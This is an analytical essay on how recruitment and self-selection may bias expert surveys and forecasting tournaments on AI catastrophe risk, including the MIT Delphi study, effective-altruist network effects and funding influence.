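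The team recruited experts in four ways. It compiled a database of conference attendees, authors and people colleagues had recommended, and e-mailed them directly. It also asked participants to nominate colleagues (snowball sampling), let people nominate themselves through a public form, and approached people through professional networks.

The team could track only the database and the nominations. Through these it invited 826 people, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Subtracting them from the 272 leaves 109 people, or 40% of the panel, who came through the public form or the team's networks, so the panel as a whole has no response rate. (If "completed" means all three rounds, the untracked share of those who finished is smaller, at 51 of 214, or 24%.)

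To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three qualified through their experience. The team checked this with screening questions, so it relied on self-reports. The criteria define a different population from the one AI Impacts surveys, because they exclude university researchers who publish on machine learning but have never worked on its risks. Staff of frontier companies are again scarce, at nine of the 227 people who named their type of employer.

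The paper lists 183 authors besides the core team of five, and many of them sat on the panel. About one in five of the 183 gives "Independent" as their affiliation. If the team offered authorship in advance, the offer would have appealed most to people building a career in AI risk. But the author list lets outsiders identify many of the participants, which most surveys do not allow.

### A different group of judges for each risk

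After joining, participants chose which of the 24 risks they had expertise in, about eight on average, and rated the severity of only those. Transparency had the largest group, with 163 people, and environmental harm the smallest, with 34. (The tracked channels also produced 163 people, by coincidence.) MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the severity results as the judgement of a panel of 272, but at most 163 of them rated any one risk.

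This second selection can change a ranking even if the panel itself is perfectly representative. In an invented panel of 200 experts, 50 people put the chance of a catastrophe from risk A at 30%, and the other 150 put it at 6%. The mean is 12%. Opinion about risk B has exactly the same division, though the 50 alarmed people may be different ones. People tend to specialise in A because it frightens them, and in B because employers hire for it:

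| Risk | Alarmed experts who claim expertise | Other experts who claim expertise | Total raters | Their mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 150 | 80 | 18% |
| B | 20 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 80 | 12% |

The published ranking would put A well above B, although the full panel considers them equally dangerous. The difference would look real because the 95% confidence intervals, about 15% to 21% for A and 10% to 14% for B, don't overlap. Readers also couldn't spot the problem from the number of raters, since both risks have 80.

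Further Delphi rounds would not correct the mistaken ranking and could make it look even more certain. If all 80 raters of risk A moved halfway towards their group's average, the mean would stay at 18% and the interval would shrink by half.

Saeri and colleagues reasonably relied on specialists, arguing that telling 24 technical risks apart requires knowledge that generalists lack. The alarmed people in the example may have become alarmed by studying risk A closely, in which case 18% is a better estimate than 12%. Specialists can also be calmer than outsiders, because they know which feared scenarios are technically implausible. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that people may be particularly concerned about their own areas, and that those who nominate themselves may be more concerned than other experts. With ratings from specialists alone, readers can't tell how much of the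 specialists' concern, or lack of it, reflects knowledge and how much reflects selection.

The team could separate them better by also asking each participant to rate three randomly chosen risks outside their expertise. With 272 participants, that would produce 816 extra ratings, an average of 34 per risk, which is as many as environmental harm received from its specialists. The choice of raters would hardly matter for risks that specialists and non-specialists rated similarly. For the other risks, the written comments might show whether the specialists knew something the non-specialists had missed.

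The existing survey data allow a partial check, which is to compare two risks only among people who rated both. The specialist groups overlap enough for this, since pairs of risks must have at least 31 raters in common on average. The comparison would remove any difference that arises because one group is more pessimistic about everything, but not the effect in the example, where people specialise in a risk because that risk in particular worries them.

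### The severity ranking

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. Experts answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

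| Risk | Specialists | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophe, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

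"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals.

The order of these five is almost meaningless. False information would have moved from fifth place to first if four of its 71 specialists had rated it one point higher, and a slight difference in who claimed expertise could easily produce such a change.

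The ranking also depends on the measure. False information drops from the top five to seventh or lower when risks are ranked by probability of catastrophe instead of average severity. It falls below misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones), at about 17%, and governance failure, at about 14%. Its average severity is high, so experts must have expected it to cause substantial harm short of catastrophe. The probabilities are more useful to a policymaker who wants to prevent the worst outcomes, and the averages to one who wants to reduce harm overall.

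Readers of the online charts may misunderstand the probabilities, because MIT's *Delphi findings* describes the default bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Participants spread points across all five levels, so a bar of 21% means they gave Catastrophic an average probability of 21%, not that 21% of them chose it.

The most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual. Including experts who are more alarmed about AI risks in general would affect this count more than the ranking. Suppose that the untracked 40% of the panel gave probabilities twice as high as everyone else, and made up 40% of each specialist group. The people from the tracked channels would then have averaged about 15% for dangerous capabilities, but only 9% for false information. Several of the 18 risks could fall below 10% if only their answers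 were counted. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could also move a risk across it.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and inequality and power centralisation were each at 11%. The estimate for environmental harm is the least reliable of these because only 34 people rated that risk. If three of them had given a probability of 60%, the other 31 would have averaged about 7%, so a few very worried people in a small specialist group can push a risk above 10%.

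These probabilities are far above the 0.35% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But the tournament counted only the death of more than 10% of humanity as a catastrophe, whereas a loss of $100 billion was enough in the Delphi study. The Delphi figures are also means, while the tournament's are medians. So the gap between 0.35% and 21% provides almost no evidence about the effect of recruitment.

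The severity scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test. It also treats a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule as equally severe, though some experts might consider authoritarian rule much worse. Two specialist groups could therefore give different ratings partly because they had different kinds of harm in mind.

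Saeri and colleagues report severity for the whole panel without separating the four channels. They have released the data, so anyone could compare self-nominated experts with the rest if the files record how each person joined. The comparison would be weak for a single risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, with roughly 50 people from tracked channels and 34 from the others, it could reliably detect only a difference of 13 points or more. Combining all 24 risks would better test whether self-nominated experts are more alarmed in general.

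### What the whole panel was most concerned about

In a separate question, the team avoided selection by expertise by showing everyone all 24 risks and asking them to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

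Some of the 272 people must not have answered, because no whole number out of 272 rounds to 21.6%. The five published percentages are consistent with a total of 213, one fewer than the number who completed all three rounds. If 213 people answered, 57 chose weapons and cyberattacks and 46 chose dangerous capabilities, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both lists. This is moderately good evidence that they did not rank high on severity merely because alarmed specialists rated them. The original recruitment could still have affected the results, since everyone who answered the concern question came through the same four channels.

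The lists differ more on overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to risks outside their field, or may care about harms that the severity scale misses. Specialists in overreliance may also worry about it less than their colleagues do. The two questions were worded differently, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

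The mix of specialists can still affect the concern ranking. Severity depends on the opinions of the people who claim expertise in a risk, while concern depends partly on how many of them the panel contains. Suppose that 40% of the specialists in any risk would choose it as a top concern, compared with 10% of other people. In a panel of 272 experts, 27% would choose a risk that had 155 specialists, and 14% would choose one that had 34. Recruiting more environmental researchers would then raise environmental harm in the ranking even if nobody's opinion changed.

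The results suggest that this effect was not dominant. Transparency and governance failure had the most specialists, at 163 and 155, but neither was among the top five concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, although only 84 people claimed expertise in the subject.

The choice of categories may matter more, as it did for the preprint authors' greatest worries. The team listed disinformation and loss of consensus reality separately, although they are closely related. A combined category would have had between 22% and 44% support, depending on how many people chose both. Near the upper end of that range, it would have had far more support than weapons.

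### Safeguards rated by the same 76 people

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how well 27 measures would reduce four systemic risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They invited 303 people based on recognised contributions, such as influential publications or leadership of professional organisations, and 76 (25%) responded.

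The team could compare the fields of respondents with those of everyone it invited. AI safety experts made up 35.6% of the people invited and 38.2% of the respondents, so they were about 1.1 times as likely to answer as other invitees. Even if they were 40 percentage points more likely than others to endorse a measure, this imbalance would raise overall support by only about one point. In LEAP, people with EA ties were 2.4 times as likely to join as others.

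The comparison doesn't show whether supporters of regulation were more willing to respond than other people in the same field. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and some sceptics of regulation may have ignored its invitation.

Everyone in the survey's sample was asked about all 27 measures, so differences between specialist groups could not change the order of the measures the way they could change the order of risks in the Delphi study. Especially large shares of respondents agreed that three of the measures would be effective across all four risks. Depending on the risk, the share was 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, 70% to 86% for risk assessments before a model's release, and 62% to 87% for audits by outside parties.

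Selection affected the list of measures before the survey began. The team looked for measures that experts had already recommended or that matched good practice in risk management. It then refined the list at a workshop during a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research centre. Before the workshop, 15 attendees had rated an earlier list of 37 measures. High support for nearly everything on such a list is unsurprising, and a measure that the team did not include could not rank first.

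The results are good evidence that academics and non-profit staff who know the field favour outside scrutiny. Only about six of the 76 respondents came from industry, too few to show whether the companies that would have to carry out the measures agree. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well under competent regulators. Someone could expect audits to work under those conditions and still think another measure deserves priority in practice. The survey also can't show which of the four risks matters most, because it covered only ways of reducing them.

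### Research priorities from three or four ratings

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. For each area, respondents rated from 1 to 5 whether solving its central problems would greatly reduce severe harm, and whether spending $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

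The team mainly invited researchers whose papers it had cited as leading examples of each area. This is an efficient way to find people who understand a narrow technical subject, but it also means asking them whether their own field deserves funding. Respondents then selected the categories that matched their expertise. The survey was anonymous, so the team could not check whether respondents had favoured their own work.

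Of 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. O'Brien and colleagues give the response rate as 10.6%, though these figures work out to 10.3%. They acknowledge that some recipients may have forwarded the link to people outside the sample, so the true rate may be even lower. The 53 people gave 546 assessments across 105 areas, an average of about five per area, so one respondent from outside the sample could noticeably change an area's score.

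The top-ranked area was research on how new abilities emerge as AI models grow. Its score of 21.25 was the product of its average ratings for importance (5.00, from three ratings) and tractability (4.25, from four). If a fourth person had rated its importance at 3, the neutral answer, the score would have fallen to 19.1 and the area would have dropped to joint fourth. A rating of 2 would have moved it to joint eighth. The 15 areas the team presents as most promising had between three and 16 ratings each.

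Areas with few ratings are more likely to appear at the top or bottom of such a list, because an average of three answers varies much more by chance than an average of 16. Four of the top five had only three or four ratings. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, in fourth place, had nine. The team excluded 29 areas with fewer than three ratings, but that minimum is too low to help much.

O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and interpret this as a strong signal for funders. That reading is generous, because respondents typically rated about ten areas, mostly in fields where they had chosen to work, and someone who saw no promise in any of them would probably have changed jobs.

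The broader pattern is more credible than the individual ranks because it draws on many areas and many respondents. Practical work on evaluating and monitoring AI systems tended to score well, while traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. People with expertise in theory gave it low ratings, which is better evidence than the high ratings evaluation received from its own specialists, because respondents promoting their own fields would have rated them highly. However, the question put theory at a disadvantage, since theoretical work rarely prevents severe harm within two years of a grant. A funder could reasonably use the survey to draw up a shortlist for short-term grants, but should consult people outside each area before choosing between the first and tenth items on it.

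## Whether recruitment through effective-altruist networks distorts the estimates

Experts who nominate themselves or join through colleagues may share an outlook as well as a profession. Critics of AI risk estimates usually have one outlook in mind, that of effective altruism (EA). Their objection comes down to this argument:

1. Some expert samples contain a far larger share of people with EA ties than the field they describe.
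2. People with EA ties give higher estimates of AI risk than their colleagues.
3. Better knowledge of the subject does not explain the difference.
4. Therefore these samples overstate what informed experts believe.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Recruiting too many people with EA ties would not distort the estimates if those people held typical opinions. If they were more worried because they understood the subject better, leaving them out would make the sample less informed.

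### How common EA ties are

Whether the 2022 tournament had too many people with EA ties depends on whom it was meant to represent. About 42% of its experts had attended an EA meetup. Among the prominent AI researchers, economists and policy specialists first invited to the later LEAP panel, about 14% had EA ties, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. The two measures differ, but EA ties were clearly more common in the tournament than in that population. But if the tournament was meant to represent people who study human extinction for a living, 42% may be about right, because EA has encouraged many people to enter that small field.

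The tournament's organisers accept much of the criticism. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, calls the experts "in many ways a convenience sample" and their recruitment "somewhat ad hoc". The team had asked its professional contacts to forward the invitation, and about 500 people applied. Karger says that some of the experts had EA connections and that they may have been younger than readers would expect. He would have liked to start with about 2,000 people chosen by a clear rule, and mentions the AI Impacts surveys as an example of that approach.

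AI Impacts does not ask its survey respondents about EA ties, so nobody knows how many have them. The number is probably small, since the team writes to every author it can reach, whatever their social connections. AI Impacts reports that Grace recognises only a very small fraction of respondents' names, though friends do mention having taken part. It also argues that its organisers should be better known among researchers who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Asia. If familiarity with the organisers were inflating the results, the American-educated group should be more worried. But in 2023 the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher in the Asian-educated group.

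### Whether people with EA ties give higher estimates

None of the surveys and tournaments described so far has published separate extinction estimates for people with and without EA ties. The movement's interest in preventing extinction suggests that people with ties are more worried, and the few safety researchers in Field's survey were far more concerned about catastrophe than other participants. The worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also came largely through EA contacts, but the team had asked those contacts for worried people, so the group's high estimates aren't evidence about the movement in general.

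The tournament's results are less one-sided. Its AI experts gave a lower median estimate than the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys, though their estimate was for a narrower outcome.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also compared the tournament's estimates with those of the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a well-known statement of EA thinking about extinction. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of 100 to 1. The tournament's domain experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. The reader had expected a sample with so many EA members to give a lower nuclear figure than Ord's, especially since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. The experts' nuclear figure came from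 at most 12 specialists, whose EA ties are unknown, but the experts as a group were evidently not repeating the movement's best-known numbers.

EA ideas could also have reached participants with no ties to the movement. The organisers supplied background material with seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One critic of the tournament thought that these estimates came mostly from EA sources and that the experts had been reluctant to stray far from them. A participant who put extinction at 22% suspected the opposite effect, that others had kept their estimates low because they treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable figure. Superforecasters received the same material, so it can explain the gap between the groups only if it influenced them less.

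Even without a direct measurement, simple arithmetic shows how large the distortion could be. Let $s$ be the share of people with EA ties in the sample, $f$ their share in the field, and $m$ the ratio of their mean risk estimate to everyone else's. The sample mean then exceeds the field's mean by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + s(m-1)}{1 + f(m-1)}.$$

The 5% share in the table below is an assumption. The last row describes a hypothetical author list in which 2% of people have EA ties and are three times as likely to respond as the rest.

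| Sample | Share with EA ties in sample | Share in field | Overstatement if $m = 2$ | If $m = 5$ | If $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 42% | 14% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Tournament experts | 42% | 5% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| LEAP before weighting | 28% | 14% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Hypothetical author list | 6% | 2% | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

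Over-representation could therefore have doubled the tournament experts' mean if people with EA ties were several times as worried as their colleagues. It is unlikely to explain the whole eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters, although that gap is between medians, which over-representation can affect differently. On the author list, even if people with EA ties were much more likely to respond, the mean would change by less than it did with question wording in the AI Impacts surveys, unless $m$ were very large.

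### Worried before joining, or worried after studying

The third premise is the hardest to test. People may enter AI risk research and its social networks because they are already worried, or they may enter for other reasons and become worried once they study the problem. A survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers belong to a network concerned with AI safety. A survey finds that 50 of the 100 members are worried about extinction, along with 45 of the 900 non-members. Two very different histories would produce exactly this result:

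| | Worried people join | Members become worried |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worried at the start | 95 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Joiners already worried when they joined | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Joiners persuaded by studying the subject | 0 | 45 |
| Members worried at the time of the survey | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Non-members worried at the time of the survey | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |

If all 1,000 researchers studied the subject and reacted as the members had, 95 would be worried under the first history and 500 under the second. A sample from the network would greatly overstate concern among informed experts in the first case. In the second, it would be accurate, and a representative survey of all 1,000 would greatly understate that concern because it finds only 95 worried people.

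Even the second history doesn't prove that members learned something true, because people also adopt the opinions of friends, colleagues and employers. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, possibly because most of the people they knew were worried about AI.

People with long experience of AI also disagree about its risks. Among prominent AI researchers, Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The Forecasting Research Institute found that short-run accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk, so it can't show which side knows more.

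To find out whether people were already worried about AI when they entered the field or became worried afterwards, researchers would have to measure their opinions before they enter. A safety course with more suitable applicants than places could survey all of them, choose participants by lottery, and survey everyone again one and three years later. The first survey would show how worried applicants were compared with other researchers of the same age, and any later difference between those who won and lost the lottery would be an effect of the course. To distinguish learning from social pressure, the organisers could give some participants the same readings to study alone. The LEAP team already surveys the same people repeatedly and has recorded their EA ties, so it could run a simpler test by checking whether members who start working on AI risk become more concerned than those who don't.

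### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

One study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), measured opinions before and after people heard the case for concern, although only about an hour apart. It surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

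About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Coded at the middle of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people had previously heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
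|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' answers support the idea that learning about the arguments makes people more worried. But 93% of the audience already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which supports the idea that worried people seek the subject out. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, but choosing to attend probably accounts for much of the difference.

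Before the talk, estimates of risk were not significantly related to familiarity. Field found a clear relationship in his survey, where those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. The difference may come from recruitment. People who knew little about AI risk but came to the talk were presumably unusual in finding the title interesting or alarming. Selecting people in this way can hide a relationship between familiarity and concern that exists in the wider population.

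The experiment can't show that the newcomers became better informed. They heard a talk by Soares, who was one of the two researchers and is one of the most committed advocates of concern about AI risk. They then answered the same questions again in the same room, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that participants may have felt pressure to give higher figures. Participants rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, and 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey had no matching second one.

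A parallel event with a well-known sceptic as the speaker would be a valuable control. If newcomers lowered their estimates by 12 points there, that would suggest they tend to move towards the views of whoever is speaking. A follow-up after six months would show whether either effect lasts.

### Critics of the estimates and the replies

Some critics think that changing who answers would not help much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification" in such estimates. They accept that existential risks are always somewhat speculative and that waiting for concrete evidence may mean waiting too long. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and note that governments spend little effort on the possibility of an alien invasion. They object to basing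 policy on forecasts of rare or unique events that depend on more than physical laws. On this view, even a perfectly representative survey of AI researchers would be a poor guide to the probability of extinction.

One reply is that unreliable estimates are as much a problem for people who consider the risk negligible, because without a reliable estimate they can't say that precautions are unnecessary. Defenders of forecasting add that explicit probabilities let others see who was right, at least on questions that resolve. AI Impacts argues that governments act on guesses about the future whatever they do, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is advising a minister.

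AI Impacts also uses its survey for a more modest purpose, to rebut the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Thousands of answers from published researchers refute this claim even if the sample is somewhat biased, because refuting it only requires that a substantial number of ordinary researchers are worried. Selection through EA networks matters much more for the claim that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or 10%.

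Critics of the tournament in online discussions have focused on the sample. One argued that a survey answered by every AI expert would probably produce a lower median, because worried people are more likely to take part. The same critic questioned whether AI experts are the right people to ask. Extinction by AI would involve a struggle that humanity loses, and a specialist in training language models has no special knowledge of weapons, governments or war. Superforecasters may know more about these subjects. This second criticism would apply even if none of the experts had ties to effective altruism.

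Defenders answer that specialists in any hazard are self-selected. People who study volcanoes or epidemics may have chosen their field partly because they thought the danger deserved attention, and people don't usually ignore their estimates for that reason. Removing everyone with EA ties would also remove any researchers who joined the movement because their work had convinced them the risk was high, so the sample would favour people who had not been convinced.

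The comparison with volcanologists is only partly convincing, because they can check their expectations against many past eruptions. A volcanologist who always predicted disaster would soon have a poor record. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI, so experts can overestimate or underestimate the risk for a whole career without being corrected by events.

Karger suggests testing whether the disagreement is about AI at all by asking both sides how close the world came to a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people who worry about AI also tend to think the world came very close, their concern may come partly from a general belief that civilisation is fragile. That belief might be correct, but it would not come from expertise in AI.

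### Selection that could lower the estimates

Superforecasters earned their title on short-run questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy. In the tournament, a rule that assumed no change beat individual participants, partly because many of the early questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Choosing people by their success on such questions may therefore favour those who are slow to expect upheaval. One participating superforecaster said that many of his colleagues suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. If selection did favour such people, it could have made the superforecasters' 0.38% median too low, much as critics think it made the experts' 3% too high.

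However, some of the most sceptical superforecasters did not take part. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three of those he approached had declined because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do something else, such as crossword puzzles. Hubert Dreyfus had refused to answer Müller and Bostrom for similar reasons. Adding three estimates of zero to the superforecasters' answers would move the median down only one or two places in the ranking, but others may have declined for the same reason without saying so.

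Karger also thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. He is not very concerned about this, because the participating experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies. That is only limited reassurance, since the same people may have been too busy for those studies too. Some readers complained that the experts represented the case for concern poorly. This was one reason the institute asked EA contacts to recommend worried participants for its 2023 study, a practice that other critics see as bias.

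In theory, worried researchers might also refuse surveys that they think publicise AI and speed up its development. The AI Impacts surveys show little sign of this. The two people who objected to the consequences of such research in 2024 feared campaigns to slow AI down or a distraction from other problems, not faster development.

Career choice may have a larger effect on surveys of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose to build AI may be inclined to think its dangers manageable. Someone who expected the technology to kill everyone would be less likely to enter the profession and more likely to leave it. A survey of conference authors would miss such people even if its list were complete and everyone responded. Adding the missing staff of frontier companies could raise or lower the average estimate, because those companies employ both enthusiastic developers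 and worried safety researchers.

### Who pays for the surveys

The clearest case of a funder taking part in recruitment is the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to EA, recommended some of the participants who were worried about AI risk. This did little damage because the team wanted people with high estimates and did not present the result as typical expert opinion. The recommendations could still have affected which arguments for concern the sceptics heard. The same practice would be a serious flaw in a study meant to measure average opinion, because a foundation's staff are likely to know and respect people who share its priorities.

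Funders could also affect results without asking for anything improper. A foundation that worries about extinction will pay for surveys about it, so researchers will produce more estimates of that risk than of others. A team hoping for another grant may advertise in places its funder knows. A likely funder may also let organizers use his name in a call for participants, as Luke Muehlhauser did for the 2022 tournament. Respondents can also have a financial interest if their jobs depend on foundations that consider AI dangerous.

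In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds to the charge that the survey is biased towards its funders, although she does not name them. She says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, and she argues that it would be strange to pay $100,000 to reduce non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to satisfy funders.

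This is a good reply to the accusation that her team deliberately distorts the survey, but it is weaker against subtler possibilities. If all the available funders share an interest in AI risk, being able to choose among them does not make a team independent of that outlook. The fixed author list is better protection, because neither Grace nor a funder can add sympathetic people to it.

No published evidence shows that sponsorship has changed who took part in these surveys or what they said. The Forecasting Research Institute has published several results that a funder hoping for alarming figures would not have welcomed, including the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate and the sceptics' failure to change their minds after a median of 80 hours' work. But nobody has tested the effect of sponsorship directly. An organisation with no stake in the debate could do so by sending the AI Impacts questionnaire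 to a random half of the next author list, under its own name and with the same $50 payment, while AI Impacts surveyed the other half.
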